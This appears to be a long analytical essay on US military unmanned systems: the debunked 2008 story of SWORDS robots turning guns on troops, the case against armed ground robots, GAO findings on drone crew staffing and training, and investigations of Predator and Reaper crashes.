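Fahey made these remarks at a 2008 robotics conference in Pittsburgh. Popular Mechanics reported them, and other outlets made the story worse with each retelling. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades*, written largely as a joke, said the robots had tried to aim at American troops soon after the robots arrived. Gizmodo's *Combat Robot Attempts Rebellion Against Human Masters* said an incident had led to the robots being recalled from the field and might have set the programme back 10 to 20 years.

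In Magnuson's fuller quotation, Fahey was explaining that the system had to work properly because, if something went badly wrong, the Army might be unable to field an armed robot for "10 to 20 years". The retelling presented that delay as the consequence of an accident that had already happened.

Corrections to the story came quickly. Fahey wrote to Wired's Danger Room blog that SWORDS was still deployed and that the Army would keep expanding its use of armed robots. Black called the story an "urban legend". Gotvald told Popular Mechanics that the robots were in Iraq, where the 3rd Infantry Division had used them for surveillance and guard duty but not used the gun in combat. He added that technical issues remained and that SWORDS had no current funding.

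Nobody withdrew the robots in the spring of 2008, and there is no good evidence that one ever aimed at American soldiers. But Black's denial was too sweeping. Fahey had said that people lost confidence in the machine, and Gotvald's statement supports him on the unsolved technical problems.

Some unwanted movements may have come after certification. Years later Magnuson, in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots*, repeated a story that one robot's chassis had moved by itself at a demonstration for senior officers shortly before deployment. If that demonstration took place in 2007, the fault appeared after the robot had passed its safety tests. The story may also have been about one of the three known incidents, misdated in retelling. Fahey spoke of the turret and Magnuson of the chassis, so they may have meant different events.

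### Did safety certification work?

On the available evidence, the safety process worked as intended. Testing exposed faults, engineers fixed those they could and added protection against others, and SWORDS hurt nobody. Purdy's briefing lists the events that testers wanted to avoid, including the first friendly-fire incident involving a robot and the first robot that an enemy captured and used against American troops, and none of them happened with SWORDS.

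Popular Mechanics thought the Army had been too timid. In a passage that The Register quotes, the magazine wrote that the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, had killed 30 people in test flights but was still in active service, while SWORDS had been "yanked because it made people nervous". The magazine was wrong about the withdrawal but had a point about the double standard. Gunshot wounds were the second most common cause of battlefield casualties at the time, after improvised bombs, so keeping soldiers in front of the robot exposed them to a real risk of being shot.

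The comparison with the Osprey is limited, because the Osprey was a huge programme with its own budget and SWORDS was three machines bought in a hurry. The armed Predator is a closer match. It was also sent to war before its tactics were finished and without a favourable verdict from independent testers, but a four-star general was pushing for it and the White House wanted to find a particular man. SWORDS had the support of a brigade commander, who asked for 20 more, according to StrategyPage.

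Certification also mattered less than either view assumes. Certification meant that the remaining risk to commanders' own troops was considered acceptable, but the commanders declined to take it. Because the robots then sat still and never fired, their deployment produced almost no evidence about whether this caution was justified.

### The case against using even a safe one

Safety certification concerns the danger a weapon poses to its own side, but the most thorough argument against SWORDS was about the danger to everyone else. *Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010), a Naval War College paper by an Army lieutenant colonel, advised commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan not to use lethally armed ground robots at all. It called the decision to stop the SWORDS trial wise, whatever the reason for it.

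Shay argues that soldiers are more likely to make mistakes when they work through a robot. Soldiers may legally attack only combatants, who in these wars often looked like civilians, and a robot's camera gives a narrower and less detailed view than looking directly. Radio signals also fade quickly in concrete and steel, so in a town the operator must stay within a few dozen yards of the robot and watch for danger while studying the screen.

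The paper also argues from the Army's counterinsurgency manuals, which told soldiers to use force precisely and win over the population. A machine that drives into a family's home and opens fire would suggest that Americans valued their own safety above the lives of the people they had come to protect. Shay also thought many troops were not ready for a tool that put more distance between them and the people they shot. In a 2006 Army survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq, only about 40 percent agreed they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.

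Supporters of armed robots cited the Predator drone. Shay replied that a drone can reach targets in remote mountains where no ground force could arrive in time, whereas the operator of a ground robot is already close to the target. The operator also could not work from Nevada, because over a satellite link about half a second passes between an event in front of the camera and the robot's response. A robot moving at a slow walking pace covers 18 inches in that time, enough to run into a bomb that has just come into view.

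The counterinsurgency argument seems to me the strongest part of the paper.

One objection to the legal argument is that an operator behind a wall can wait and look again, because waiting too long risks only the robot. Nobody could test either claim, since SWORDS never fired in combat. The paper is also mainly about robots that enter buildings and tunnels, so it is less relevant to the Army's three armed SWORDS, which were used at guard posts.

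### The order for 80 more, and what followed

The Army authorised the purchase of 80 more SWORDS under an urgent request, but its acquisition office never sought the money, and the robots were never built. At $200,000 each, they would have cost about $16 million, less than the Pentagon had planned to spend on 163 bomb-disposal robots in 2004. Price alone is therefore unlikely to explain why the office never sought the money.

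Foster-Miller's new owner, QinetiQ, developed a successor to SWORDS called MAARS, with a heavier machine gun and four grenade launchers. The company advertised it as safer and easier to control. In 2010 it gave a firing demonstration in a mock village at Fort Benning, Georgia, with money from the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory. That November the Secretary of the Navy set a goal of one section of armed ground robots for every Marine infantry battalion, according to *Robots in the Fight* (Thompson, 2012).

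The Army was also developing a 3.5-ton unmanned vehicle that could carry weapons for a platoon, along with a navigation system to let the vehicle drive partly by itself. In July 2011 the Army cancelled both, telling Congress that progress on the navigation system did not justify more investment.

Almost a decade after SWORDS reached Iraq, Magnuson found that the American inventory had no armed ground robots and that neither the Army nor the Marine Corps had a formal programme to buy any. The medium-sized robot the Army ordered in 2017 was meant to find and clear mines, bombs and chemical hazards, the same kind of work PackBot and TALON had done in Iraq.

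## Training and written doctrine during the aircraft surge, 2003 to 2017

Drone crews did much of their learning on the job for more than a decade, which commanders would not let soldiers do with an armed ground robot. The Air Force flew four round-the-clock patrols in fiscal 2003, 15 in 2007, 36 in 2009 and 57 in 2012, according to GAO's *Air Force* (2014). Each increase took crews and instructors away from teaching newcomers, updating manuals and other work. The services' main shared manual caught up in September 2011, but training still had not in early 2017.

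The most detailed account is a GAO audit published in March 2010. Over 18 months, the auditors visited bases and the Army's National Training Center in California, and reviewed drone manuals to see whether they reflected what crews had learned in the wars. They also interviewed Air Force and Army drone units, in the United States and Iraq, that were preparing to deploy or had returned between May and September 2009. The units were not chosen at random, so a finding about four of seven platoons cannot be generalized to the whole Army. The findings on staffing rules and manuals are firmer because those rules and manuals applied well beyond the sampled units.

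### Too few people for the flying

The Army sized its Shadow platoons on the assumption that the aircraft would fly 12 hours a day, or up to 16 for short periods. Platoon members told GAO that in Iraq the aircraft routinely flew 24 hours a day for long stretches. The Army had concluded at least three times since 2006 that the platoons were too small, but by March 2010 it had not formally enlarged them. A vision statement from October 2009 promised more operators and maintenance soldiers by 2014, but included no detailed plan for how many posts would be added or where they would come from.

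The Air Force's problem was finding enough pilots. It used only officers as drone pilots, and until 2010 all of them had trained on crewed aircraft. As demand grew, it extended the tours of pilots on loan from other squadrons, called up more from the Air National Guard and Reserve, and in 2008 stopped letting the borrowed pilots leave their drone assignments. From 2009 it also sent some new pilots straight from flight school to drones, and expected to get about 100 a year this way. Officials told GAO that this would be hard to continue without weakening other parts of the Air Force, which needed the same pilots.

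In 2009 the Air Force also tried a separate course for officers who had not been through pilot training. When the auditors looked, its first graduates had not been trained to take off or land a Predator, so more experienced pilots did that for them. A pilot in Nevada could manage without the skill because launch crews in the war zone handled takeoffs and landings. The bigger gap was that the Air Force had not decided how much training these officers needed in total. It expected to wait at least six months after the second class graduated before it could judge how they performed in combat.

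The trial led to a permanent career field for drone pilots in 2010, but recruiting was difficult. In fiscal 2013 the Air Force recruited 110 of the 179 new drone pilots it wanted, according to GAO. Officials said that potential recruits knew little about the work, much of which was classified, and that some people in the Air Force looked down on flying from the ground. Drone pilots had also done worse than the average officer on 20 of 24 promotion boards since 2006. The first stage of drone training cost about $65,000 per pilot, compared with $557,000 for the corresponding stage on crewed aircraft, so training costs were not the obstacle.

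The Air Force could have used enlisted personnel to fly drones, as the Army and Marine Corps did. In the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Performance Audit of Department of Defense Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance* (2012), congressional staff recommended that the Air Force consider this option. Air Force officials told GAO that they had chosen officers because drones flew in complex airspace and sometimes fired missiles. By early 2014, they had not formally studied whether enlisted pilots would do the job worse.

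The Air Force's staffing standard, based on a 2008 study, was ten pilots for each round-the-clock Predator patrol. That was probably too few, because the study left out launching and landing aircraft, safety evaluations and some administrative work. But GAO found that squadrons usually had between 7 and 8.5 pilots per patrol, and officials said the number sometimes fell to six. With seven pilots, each flew over 40 percent more than the standard assumed.

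The Air Force warned in its own instructions that low crew ratios reduced combat capability and flight safety. Its officials said they had tried to refuse some requests for more patrols for this reason, but the Joint Staff, which settles such disputes between field commanders and the services, had overruled some of the refusals. At least part of the shortage was therefore deliberate, because senior officers knew that crews were overstretched and decided that the extra patrols were worth it.

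That trade also prolonged the shortage. To keep patrols flying, the Air Force took instructors from the schools that trained new crews, so fewer new pilots were available to relieve the existing ones. In fiscal 2012 it held the number of patrols at 57 to restaff the schools. The next year it resumed growth towards a requirement of 65 patrols.

The Air Force was also short of trained mechanics, so contractors did about 75 percent of the unit-level maintenance on Air Combat Command's Predators and Reapers. The Air Force wanted a training programme for military mechanics by fiscal 2012, but GAO found no service-wide plan setting out how many to train, what to teach them or what the training would cost.

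### Nowhere to practise

Even a fully staffed unit had trouble practising at home. A drone has no pilot aboard to see and avoid other aircraft, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil airspace, allowed military drones there only case by case. Most training had to take place in military airspace, where drones competed with crewed aircraft for room. Army officials told GAO that one Shadow platoon needed more than 3,000 flight hours a year to train all its operators fully. Four of the seven platoons in the sample said they had been unable to train enough people for continuous operations before deploying, and had finished the training in Iraq or Afghanistan.

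The Army created some of the obstacles itself. In 2008 it told units to store their Shadows with their trucks and other ground equipment, often far from a training range. One platoon estimated that moving, assembling and dismantling the aircraft took more than three hours of each training day.

The Pentagon had foreseen the airspace problem. In a November 2004 plan, it set a goal of giving its drones safe, routine access to national airspace by 2010, but GAO had warned that routine access for all types might take another decade or more. According to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, getting a single permission could take up to a year, and the FAA often required a crewed aircraft to follow the drone and watch for traffic. The Pentagon argued that the escort probably made a collision more likely. The FAA also had not written a safety standard for avoiding other aircraft,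 so the Pentagon could not build drones to meet one. In February 2012 Congress ordered the transportation secretary to produce rules for government drones by the end of 2015.

Drone crews also had few chances to train with the ground troops they would support. Army brigades rehearsed for two weeks at one of two large centres before they deployed. The Air Force had no drones near the one in Louisiana. At the California centre, GAO found three further limits:

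- The wing that flew the Predators and Reapers had sent every aircraft overseas except those it needed for basic training and tests.
- When a drone was available, the Air Force used about half its flying time to train its own crews.
- The Air National Guard's Predators could come only in daylight, because they had to cross civil airspace with an observer watching them.

In training, the Army often used crewed aircraft as stand-ins for drones. Soldiers could practise requesting and directing air support with them, but the aircraft could not stay overhead as long as a Predator. The brigades were also partly responsible for the gap in training, since they often concentrated on their own Shadow drones and put little emphasis on planning for Air Force drones.

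Simulators helped drone crews less than they should have. Crews watch screens even on real missions, so a good simulation can look and feel almost the same. However, the Air Force planned to field its Reaper simulator before crews could use it to practise releasing weapons, a function due in fiscal 2011. The Shadow simulator could not reproduce the laser designators and radio relays that the Army was adding to aircraft in combat, and operators told GAO they feared deploying without having practised with this equipment. The Predator and Reaper simulators did not meet the security requirements of the network that other Air Force crews used for combined exercises, so they could not join it. Two years later, the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence still described the simulated video as "cartoonish".

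### The manuals

By July 2007 the services had a shared tactics manual and a joint concept of operations, which described how drones from different services should work together. GAO called these an important first step. But the documents were hard to keep current because crews invented new uses for the aircraft every few months.

| Publication | State in March 2010 | Later revision |
|---|---|---|
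| Tactics manual shared by the services | Last updated August 2006; lacked detail on convoy support, irregular warfare, relaying communications and supporting artillery and other fires | September 2011 |
| Joint concept of operations | Third version in preparation | November 2011 |
| Predator tactics manuals | Not formally updated since 2006 | Conference planned for 2010; outcome not established |
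| Reaper tactics manual | Air Force had postponed the conferences meant to produce a first version | Conference planned for 2010; outcome not established |
| Global Hawk tactics manual | First version written in 2009 | Not established |
| Marine Corps Shadow manual | Close to completion, though the Marines began deploying the aircraft in fiscal 2008 | Not established |

The delay hurt drone operators least. Some squadrons kept draft manuals that described their current methods, but planners and the pilots of crewed aircraft could not see them. Many of the published manuals were technical guides for operators and did little to help an infantry commander choose between a Shadow and a Predator. Units filled the gap by making their own reference sheets, but nobody had formally checked these, and they might not reach the next unit that needed them.

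The Air Force's drone experts were busy flying, but the services had also left jobs for writing manuals empty. In 2006 the Air Force set up a squadron in Nevada, with staff from several services, mainly to keep tactics manuals up to date. In August 2009 the squadron still had no drone experts, according to GAO. Neither the Air Force nor the Army had filled its posts there, despite an agreement between their leaders.

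The services also wrote separate manuals for the same or similar aircraft. The Air Force produced its Global Hawk manual without the Navy, which was flying a version of the same aircraft. The Marines consulted the Army only a little about the Shadow, which the Army had operated since 2002. The Air Force did not plan to invite the Army to help revise the Predator manuals, although the Army had just begun deploying a very similar drone.

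The Pentagon agreed that the services should coordinate their manuals but only partly accepted a recommendation to assign people to update them. It replied that advice on drone tactics belonged in general joint manuals rather than drone-only publications. This makes some sense, because an officer planning artillery fire is more likely to open the artillery manual than one about drones, but it does not explain why Predator crews were using a four-year-old manual.

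GAO later closed both recommendations as implemented, and recorded that the shared tactics manual and the concept of operations now covered all the department's drones. The manual had gone five years without a new edition, through the years of fastest growth, and the new one appeared three months before American troops left Iraq.

### Many initiatives, nobody in charge

No office could make the services work together, which was part of the trouble. US Central Command, which ran both wars, required the services to tell it before they sent new surveillance aircraft, but service officials told GAO in 2007 that they had never heard of this procedure. Central Command had sent it to its own Army, Navy and Air Force headquarters, but did not know whether it had gone any further. The command therefore did not always learn in time that new aircraft were arriving, which could worsen existing problems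 such as limited radio bandwidth. The Pentagon replied that it already had well-defined ways to coordinate deployments, but agreed to consider a standard one.

In March 2007 the Air Force asked to become the executive agent, or lead service, for medium- and high-altitude drones. It argued that this would avoid duplicate purchases and standardise training and procedures. The Pentagon refused to put any one service in charge and instead gave an existing planning group a new charter as the Unmanned Aircraft Systems Task Force, to coordinate drone issues across the department. A separate joint centre of excellence worked on training and how forces used drones in operations.

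By November 2008 GAO had counted at least seven initiatives begun since September 2006, under several organisations. It recommended a single accountable office, clear roles for the others and a strategic plan. The Pentagon rejected the office and the plan, and partly accepted the recommendation on roles, saying it had already taken action.

The 2010 audit listed eight initiatives on training alone. Officials running one of them told GAO that they had begun by looking for a department-wide drone training strategy and discovered that there was none. The Pentagon agreed to write one. What happened next is the best evidence that coordination had failed:

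- In October 2011 the Pentagon's head of training policy told congressional staff that a full strategy might take two more years. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the department was still studying the need for one.
- In October 2013 the Pentagon hired the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to analyse drone training. It later asked RAND to write the strategy as well.
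- RAND delivered a draft in September 2014. According to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015), the draft did not discuss how the services should coordinate training, and neither did the Pentagon's instructions to RAND.
- In March 2016 GAO's Brenda Farrell was still raising the omission with a Senate committee, as Military.com reported in *Defense Department Drafting Plan for Joint UAV Training* (2016).

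GAO eventually closed the recommendation as "not implemented". By then the task force had stopped trying to improve training, although that was part of its charter. One of its officials said in 2015 that the services had no need to coordinate because they flew different aircraft on different missions. That was only partly true, since the Army's Gray Eagle resembled the Predator and the Navy's Triton resembled the Global Hawk, as the acting head of the Pentagon's readiness office pointed out.

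### Did the gap close?

In fiscal 2011 American military drones flew more than 600,000 hours, less than 10 percent of them in the United States. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence found that many new operators trained partly on missions in the war zones, beside someone more experienced. Qualified crews were not getting continuation training, the regular practice that keeps them current. The committee's staff feared a training crisis once the aircraft came home and needed airspace, but withdrawal from Afghanistan was also likely to give crews more time to practise.

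Air Force drone crews had little time for further training. In December 2014 the general in charge of Air Combat Command wrote that drone units had done "virtually no continuation training" since 2007. The secretary of the Air Force said the next month that pilots were flying six days in a row and working 13- or 14-hour days. The main drone school, at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico, had 63 percent of its planned staff.

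GAO examined the records of seven units at Creech in Nevada that were supposed to train for seven kinds of mission. On average, only 35 percent of their pilots completed the training for all seven in fiscal 2014, even though the Air Force let them count suitable combat flights as training. At least 91 percent completed it for surveillance, but only 26 percent for air interdiction, which means attacking enemy forces and supplies before they can be used. The figures are low partly because one commander, who was short of pilots, excused three of the units from training for four of the missions.

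These crews had extensive practice at the missions the wars required each day, and little at anything else. This narrow experience was tolerable in Afghanistan, but it would matter more against an enemy who could shoot down or jam the aircraft.

In March 2016 the Air Force needed close to 1,650 drone pilots and was still short by about 200, according to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2017). Temporary pilots from crewed aircraft filled 37 percent of the posts, and headquarters staff said no other Air Force career relied so heavily on temporary staff. The service had raised a retention payment to $1,500 a month in January 2015, but at first only four pilots qualified. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2016) reported that the service had still not updated its staffing requirements two years after agreeing to revise the crew ratio. A later GAO review found that the requirement for drone pilots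 had grown by 76 percent since fiscal 2013, while the requirement for fighter pilots had stayed about the same.

The Army's drone operators also got too little practice, even though the Army had filled more than 100 percent of its operator posts from fiscal 2012 to 2015. In early 2015 the Army's chief of staff ordered a review to find out whether poor training was causing drone accidents in combat. Of 65 Shadow units that were not deployed, 61 had flown fewer than 340 hours in fiscal 2014 and received one of the two lowest training ratings. They averaged 150 hours. Of the 13 deployed units, 11 had the top rating and two had the second-highest.

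Operators in all eight of GAO's Army discussion groups said they could not complete their training, though GAO did not check the Army's methods. The operators spent much of their time on guard duty, cleaning and lawn care. Most Shadow drone units belonged to larger ground formations, whose commanders often did not know what training a drone operator needed. The Army's readiness reports could not fill this gap in knowledge because they combined the drone units' figures with those of the larger formations. Officials cleared some units to deploy and learned only later that many of the units' operators had not finished training.

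The expansion had also left the Army short of qualified instructors. Between October 2012 and February 2015, 73 of the 186 operators who attended the Army's instructor course needed a waiver because they lacked the required rank, flying hours, readiness level or recent practice. In fiscal 2015 the Army stopped granting waivers for readiness level and recent practice, but it could still grant them for rank and flying hours.

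The Pentagon accepted all three of GAO's recommendations in 2015, including one to include operators' readiness in the Army's reports. But in fiscal 2015, 61 of 73 Army drone units flew less than half of the 340-hour minimum. GAO made 11 more recommendations to the two services in January 2017. The Pentagon fully accepted two and partly accepted nine, saying it was already doing much of what GAO recommended. By then, Army officials had acknowledged that poor training contributed to a drone accident rate higher than that of the Army's other aircraft.

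## What the crash investigations found

Crash reports contain some of the best evidence that missing procedures and thin training did harm. In *Birds of Prey*, Nullmeyer, Herz and colleagues (2007) reviewed 30 serious Air Force Predator accidents through fiscal 2006. Investigators cited inadequate written procedures in 11 of the accidents, more often than any other human factor, and judged the procedures a cause in five. In an overlapping count, five accidents involved a task for which the crew had no training.

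These procedures were mostly checklists and technical instructions rather than the tactics manuals that GAO criticised, but the two sets of findings support the same conclusion. The Air Force learned this because it thoroughly investigated crashes of its expensive drones. Small drones and ground robots rarely got the same attention.

### Two inquiries into one crash

In the Air Force, two boards usually investigate each of the most serious accidents, called Class A mishaps. A safety investigation board works first, in confidence, to find the cause quickly, determine whether other aircraft of the same type are at risk and recommend changes. An accident investigation board then reviews the safety board's facts, gathers more evidence and writes a public report that includes the accident board president's opinion on the cause.

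The public board is a legal inquiry. Its purposes include preserving evidence for lawsuits, claims and disciplinary action, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017) on a Predator crash. The board's president can name a cause on a preponderance of the evidence, meaning it more likely than not caused the accident. By law, nobody can use that opinion as evidence in a court case arising from the accident.

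Confidentiality helps witnesses speak frankly to the safety board, but it can also keep experts from helping the public inquiry. In 2019 an investigator looking into the loss of a Reaper found that staff from the manufacturer and the Air Force's acquisition centre could not work with the inquiry because they had already seen privileged safety information. This slowed the final report, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Crash Caused by Faulty Engine Design*.

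Whether an accident counted as Class A depended largely on the cost of the damage. In 2004 the Army put an accident in Class A if it caused at least $1 million in damage, left an Army aircraft destroyed or missing, or caused a death or permanent total disability. Class B began at $200,000 in damage and Class C at $20,000. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), a study for the Federal Aviation Administration, gives these figures. The other services used similar ones. The Class A threshold has since risen to $2.5 million.

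Many drones cost less than $1 million each. A Shadow cost $325,000, and the Pioneer, a Navy and Marine Corps reconnaissance drone, cost $650,000. The rule about destroyed aircraft might have covered them regardless of price, but until shortly before 2004 the Army classified its drones as vehicles and handled their accidents like those of trucks. Ground robots were actual vehicles. A bomb-disposal robot cost about $110,000, so driving one off a cliff would have been a Class C accident if nobody was hurt.

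Williams found that only the Air Force investigated drone accidents in great detail. Much of what the other services gave him was a single sentence per crash.

### Machine failure or human error?

The Air Force study divides its 30 accidents into two groups of 15, one from fiscal 1997 to 2003 and the other from fiscal 2004 to 2006. Safety analysts attributed nine of the earlier accidents to equipment or maintenance problems and six to operators. They attributed 12 of the later accidents to operators, two to maintainers and one to equipment failure. FlightGlobal reported that 12 of the 15 earlier accidents had mechanical causes, but the count in the paper is nine.

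Engines and other parts had become more reliable, but the crews had also changed. Nullmeyer and colleagues thought, based on interviews and their own observations, that early Predator pilots had typically flown at least two tours in another aircraft. By 2006 the average was one tour, and at least half of new sensor operators came straight from basic training. The number of crews had more than doubled in three years. All the Class A landing accidents happened in the same three years, often because a pilot continued a bad approach instead of going around for another try.

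Some of the recent crashes involved confusion between instructor and student over who was flying. In several cases, no written procedure set out who should do what, especially when something went wrong. Until shortly before the study, pilots and sensor operators could not train together as a crew in simulators.

The shift from machine to human error is less clear than the figures make it look, because analysts defined human error differently. In 2004 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, attributed 17 percent of drone mishaps to human error. A military review a year later attributed 68 percent to it. Williams found human factors, which include the design of controls as well as the behaviour of their users, in eight of 12 Predator crashes. Nearly all of those crashes happened in the period when, according to the Air Force study, equipment was the main problem.

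Much of the disagreement is about how to classify crashes involving a badly designed console. When a pilot presses a wrong key that was placed next to the right one, both the pilot and the designer have made an error. Four of the six early accidents that analysts blamed on operators were also partly caused by problems with the controls or displays. Such problems were still a cause or major factor in almost half of the later crashes.

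### How the controls caused crashes

Williams also compared the Predator with four other types. His categories overlap, since one accident can have several causes.

| Aircraft | Accidents reviewed | Involving human factors | Involving aircraft failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter (Army) | 32 | 47% | 50% |
| Shadow (Army) | 24 | 21% | 42%, plus 25% from the automatic landing system |
| Pioneer (Navy and Marines) | 239 | 28% | 65% |
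| Predator (Air Force) | 12 | 67% | 42% |
| Global Hawk (Air Force) | 3 | 1 accident | 1 accident |

The mistakes people made depended heavily on how each aircraft worked. A pilot standing beside the runway landed the Hunter and Pioneer with a hand-held controller. When the aircraft flew towards the pilot, left and right on the controller were reversed. Landing errors made up 47 percent of the Hunter's human-factors accidents and 68 percent of the Pioneer's.

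The Shadow avoided this problem by landing automatically, but its landing system contributed to six crashes. After one of these, the crew sent the damaged aircraft a command to stop its engine. A broken antenna kept the command from getting through, and it stayed pending at the control station because no acknowledgement came back. When the same station took over a second Shadow that was coming in to land, that aircraft received the pending command, shut down its engine and crashed as well.

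Predator crews faced other design hazards. One pilot accidentally started a program that erased the aircraft's internal memory in flight. The key sequence that controlled the lights was almost the same as one that cut the engine. Turning off the autopilot meant going through four menus, which took about seven seconds. Faulty planning software had set a Global Hawk's taxi speed to 155 knots without the crew's knowledge, and the aircraft ran off the runway when they told it to taxi.

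Williams concluded that an analysis of the controls and procedures could have predicted many of these accidents. Test and evaluation is supposed to include such analysis, but the military began using the Predator in war about five years before its full operational test.

### More crashes, but fewer per hour

The number of Predator crashes rose for years while the aircraft got safer. Class A mishaps increased from about two a year in the seven years to 2003 (15 in total) to five a year in the next three (another 15). Over the same time, the rate fell from 23 per 100,000 flight hours to less than 11, because the Air Force's flight hours grew faster than its mishaps.

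| Aircraft and period | Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Predator, fiscal 1997–2003 | 23 | Nullmeyer and colleagues |
| Predator, fiscal 2004–2006 | Less than 11 | Nullmeyer and colleagues |
| Predator, first dozen years | 13.7 | Washington Post, June 2014 |
| Predator, after 2009 | 4.79 | Washington Post, June 2014 |
| Reaper | 3.17 | Washington Post, June 2014 |

Keeping one patrol in the air all year takes 8,760 flight hours, so 50 patrols take 438,000. At the Predator's early rate of 13.7 Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours, a fleet flying that much would have about 60 a year. At a rate of 4.79 it would have about 21, and at the Reaper's rate about 14.

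The same calculation shows how more flying can increase the number of mishaps even as the mishap rate falls. The four patrols of fiscal 2003 would have had about five mishaps a year at the early rate. The 57 patrols of fiscal 2012 would have had about 24 at the later Predator rate, nearly five times as many, although the rate per flight hour was almost two-thirds lower.

These figures are illustrations rather than counts of lost aircraft, because some patrols used Reapers, coverage had gaps, and a Class A mishap does not always destroy the aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force's drones had 13 Class A mishaps in one year around 2011, or 3.8 per 100,000 flight hours. That implies about 340,000 flight hours.

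An Air Force officer named Montgomery told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it was "unfair" to see the Predator as unusually prone to crashing, because a small fleet was flying about ten times as many hours as a typical F-16 fighter wing. Those hours are a good explanation for the number of crashes, but not for the crash rate, which is already adjusted for hours flown. The Predator's rate was about 6.6 at the time. According to the magazine, the rate for all Air Force aircraft was 0.80 in fiscal 2009.

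It is fairer to compare the Predator with other aircraft early in their service. Nullmeyer and colleagues found that its mishap rate was falling much as the F-16's had between 1977 and 1984. By the year of the 13 mishaps, the Air Force was reporting a lower rate for its drones than for the F-16.

### Arizona, April 2006

The best-documented crash of this period was a civilian one. Early on 25 April 2006, a US Customs and Border Protection Predator B, essentially the same aircraft as the Reaper, was looking for people crossing the border near Nogales, Arizona. An employee of the manufacturer, General Atomics, was flying it. It crashed less than 100 yards from a large house, but nobody was hurt.

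This was the first drone crash that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates civil aviation accidents, formally took up. Two of its staff, Guzzetti and Schulze (2008), in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems: Identifying and Mitigating Hazards*, describe what happened:

1. The pilot's console froze. He switched control to a second, nearly identical console, which had been operating the camera, without going through the checklist.
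2. One lever did different jobs on the two consoles. In its middle position it locked the camera's iris on the second console, but on a console that was flying the aircraft it shut off the fuel. The checklist told the pilot to move the lever forward before switching. He did not, and the engine stopped.
3. The console used the same warning tone for every fault. The pilot could see that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why.
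4. To save battery power, the aircraft turned off its satellite link and its transponder, so air traffic controllers could no longer track it.
5. The pilot started the procedure for a lost link, in which the aircraft flies a preset route by itself. Without an engine it kept descending, below the point where the ground station could reach it by radio.

The engine would probably have restarted if the pilot had worked out what was wrong. It had an automatic restart system, but that needed the satellite link, which the aircraft had turned off because the engine had stopped.

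The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor, who was supposed to be in the control station. It also issued 22 recommendations, several about the design of the aircraft and console. The console had frozen nine times in three months, including twice before takeoff on the day of the crash. The operators had come to treat the freezes as routine and restarted the system each time without finding out the cause.

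Carrigan, Long and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then re-examined the accident in *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash* to find out why that pilot had been at that console. Their method sorts causes into four levels: what the operators did, the conditions they worked in, how others supervised them and how their organisations were run.

The pilot had not completed five of the 32 required training events, and General Atomics knew this when it asked for permission to let him fly. The government official who gave permission was still a trainee in the job. He gave it verbally, on condition that an instructor was present. Most of the pilot's experience was on the older Predator, where the levers did not need to match. There was no simulator for practising emergencies, and spare parts were short. The instructor was absent until the pilot called him on a mobile phone.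 When he arrived, he saw almost at once that the controls were in the wrong position.

The reanalysis relied on the NTSB's evidence, and its method included a level for organisations, so it was likely to find organisational causes. It was also a little unfair to the NTSB, whose recommendations went well beyond the pilot. Even so, the list makes it hard to believe that a more careful pilot would have been enough.

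A crash like the one in Arizona had nearly happened in July 2004, when the Coast Guard was testing a very similar aircraft. Its engine stopped when the crew switched consoles with a fuel control out of position, but they had enough height to restart it. Williams described the incident in his December 2004 report, along with a Predator that crashed after its crew did the handover steps in the wrong order and turned off the engine. The report was public 16 months before the Arizona crash.

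A similar crash followed the one in Arizona. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Human Error Doomed Reaper*, contractors preparing a ground station in Nevada set up the throttle wrongly, and the pilot doing the preflight inspection missed the mistake because part of the checklist was skipped. A different pilot later used the throttle to change altitude, and the Reaper crashed.

### A corrupted emergency route and a loose washer

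In the next case, the crew seem to have done everything right. On 7 January 2016, a pilot and sensor operator at Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri were flying a Predator on a combat mission in Central Command's region. Both were qualified and had more than 1,100 hours on the aircraft. About an hour after they took over, several warnings of failures in the wings, tail and engine computer appeared at once. The altitude reading jumped about, although the aircraft was flying level.

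The crew had never seen these warnings, and the technical manuals had no specific emergency procedures for them. The crew turned the aircraft towards its base and lost control of it two or three minutes later.

A Predator that loses contact is supposed to fly a stored emergency route. This one loaded its route after the flight computer had begun to fail, and the failure probably corrupted the route. The aircraft descended towards a point that nobody had planned. The crew tried changing its speed, altitude and throttle settings, then followed the lost-link checklist and muted their command signal. This should have put the aircraft on its emergency route, but it was already flying that route. The crew could only watch the video until the Predator hit the ground, 15 to 20 minutes after the first warnings.

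The Air Force appointed a public board a year after the crash. The board blamed "an anomaly" in the flight computer and cleared the crew. The investigation established the sequence of events fairly well but not the cause of the anomaly, which General Atomics could not explain because nobody had recovered the wreck.

In both this crash and the Arizona one, the backup depended on the system that had failed. Here, the broken computer stored and flew the emergency route, while in Arizona, restarting the engine required a link that shut down with the engine. A team looking for single points of failure before fielding might have caught either problem, and Carrigan and colleagues made this criticism of the Arizona aircraft.

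The third crash, on 10 April 2019, began when a metal washer came loose inside a Reaper's ground control station and caused an electrical short. The short sent false commands to the $11 million aircraft, which went out of control and crashed, according to Task & Purpose's *This everyday piece of hardware crashed an $11 million drone*. An Air Combat Command spokeswoman said that the fault had been fixed on the affected equipment, and newer stations have a layout meant to stop loose metal from doing the same thing.

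A drone pilot cannot feel the aircraft shudder or smell smoke, but half of the system stays on the ground and survives the crash. Investigators can find a fault in that half, such as the washer, more easily than one in an aircraft lying in hostile territory or at the bottom of the sea.

### Army drones and the newest figures

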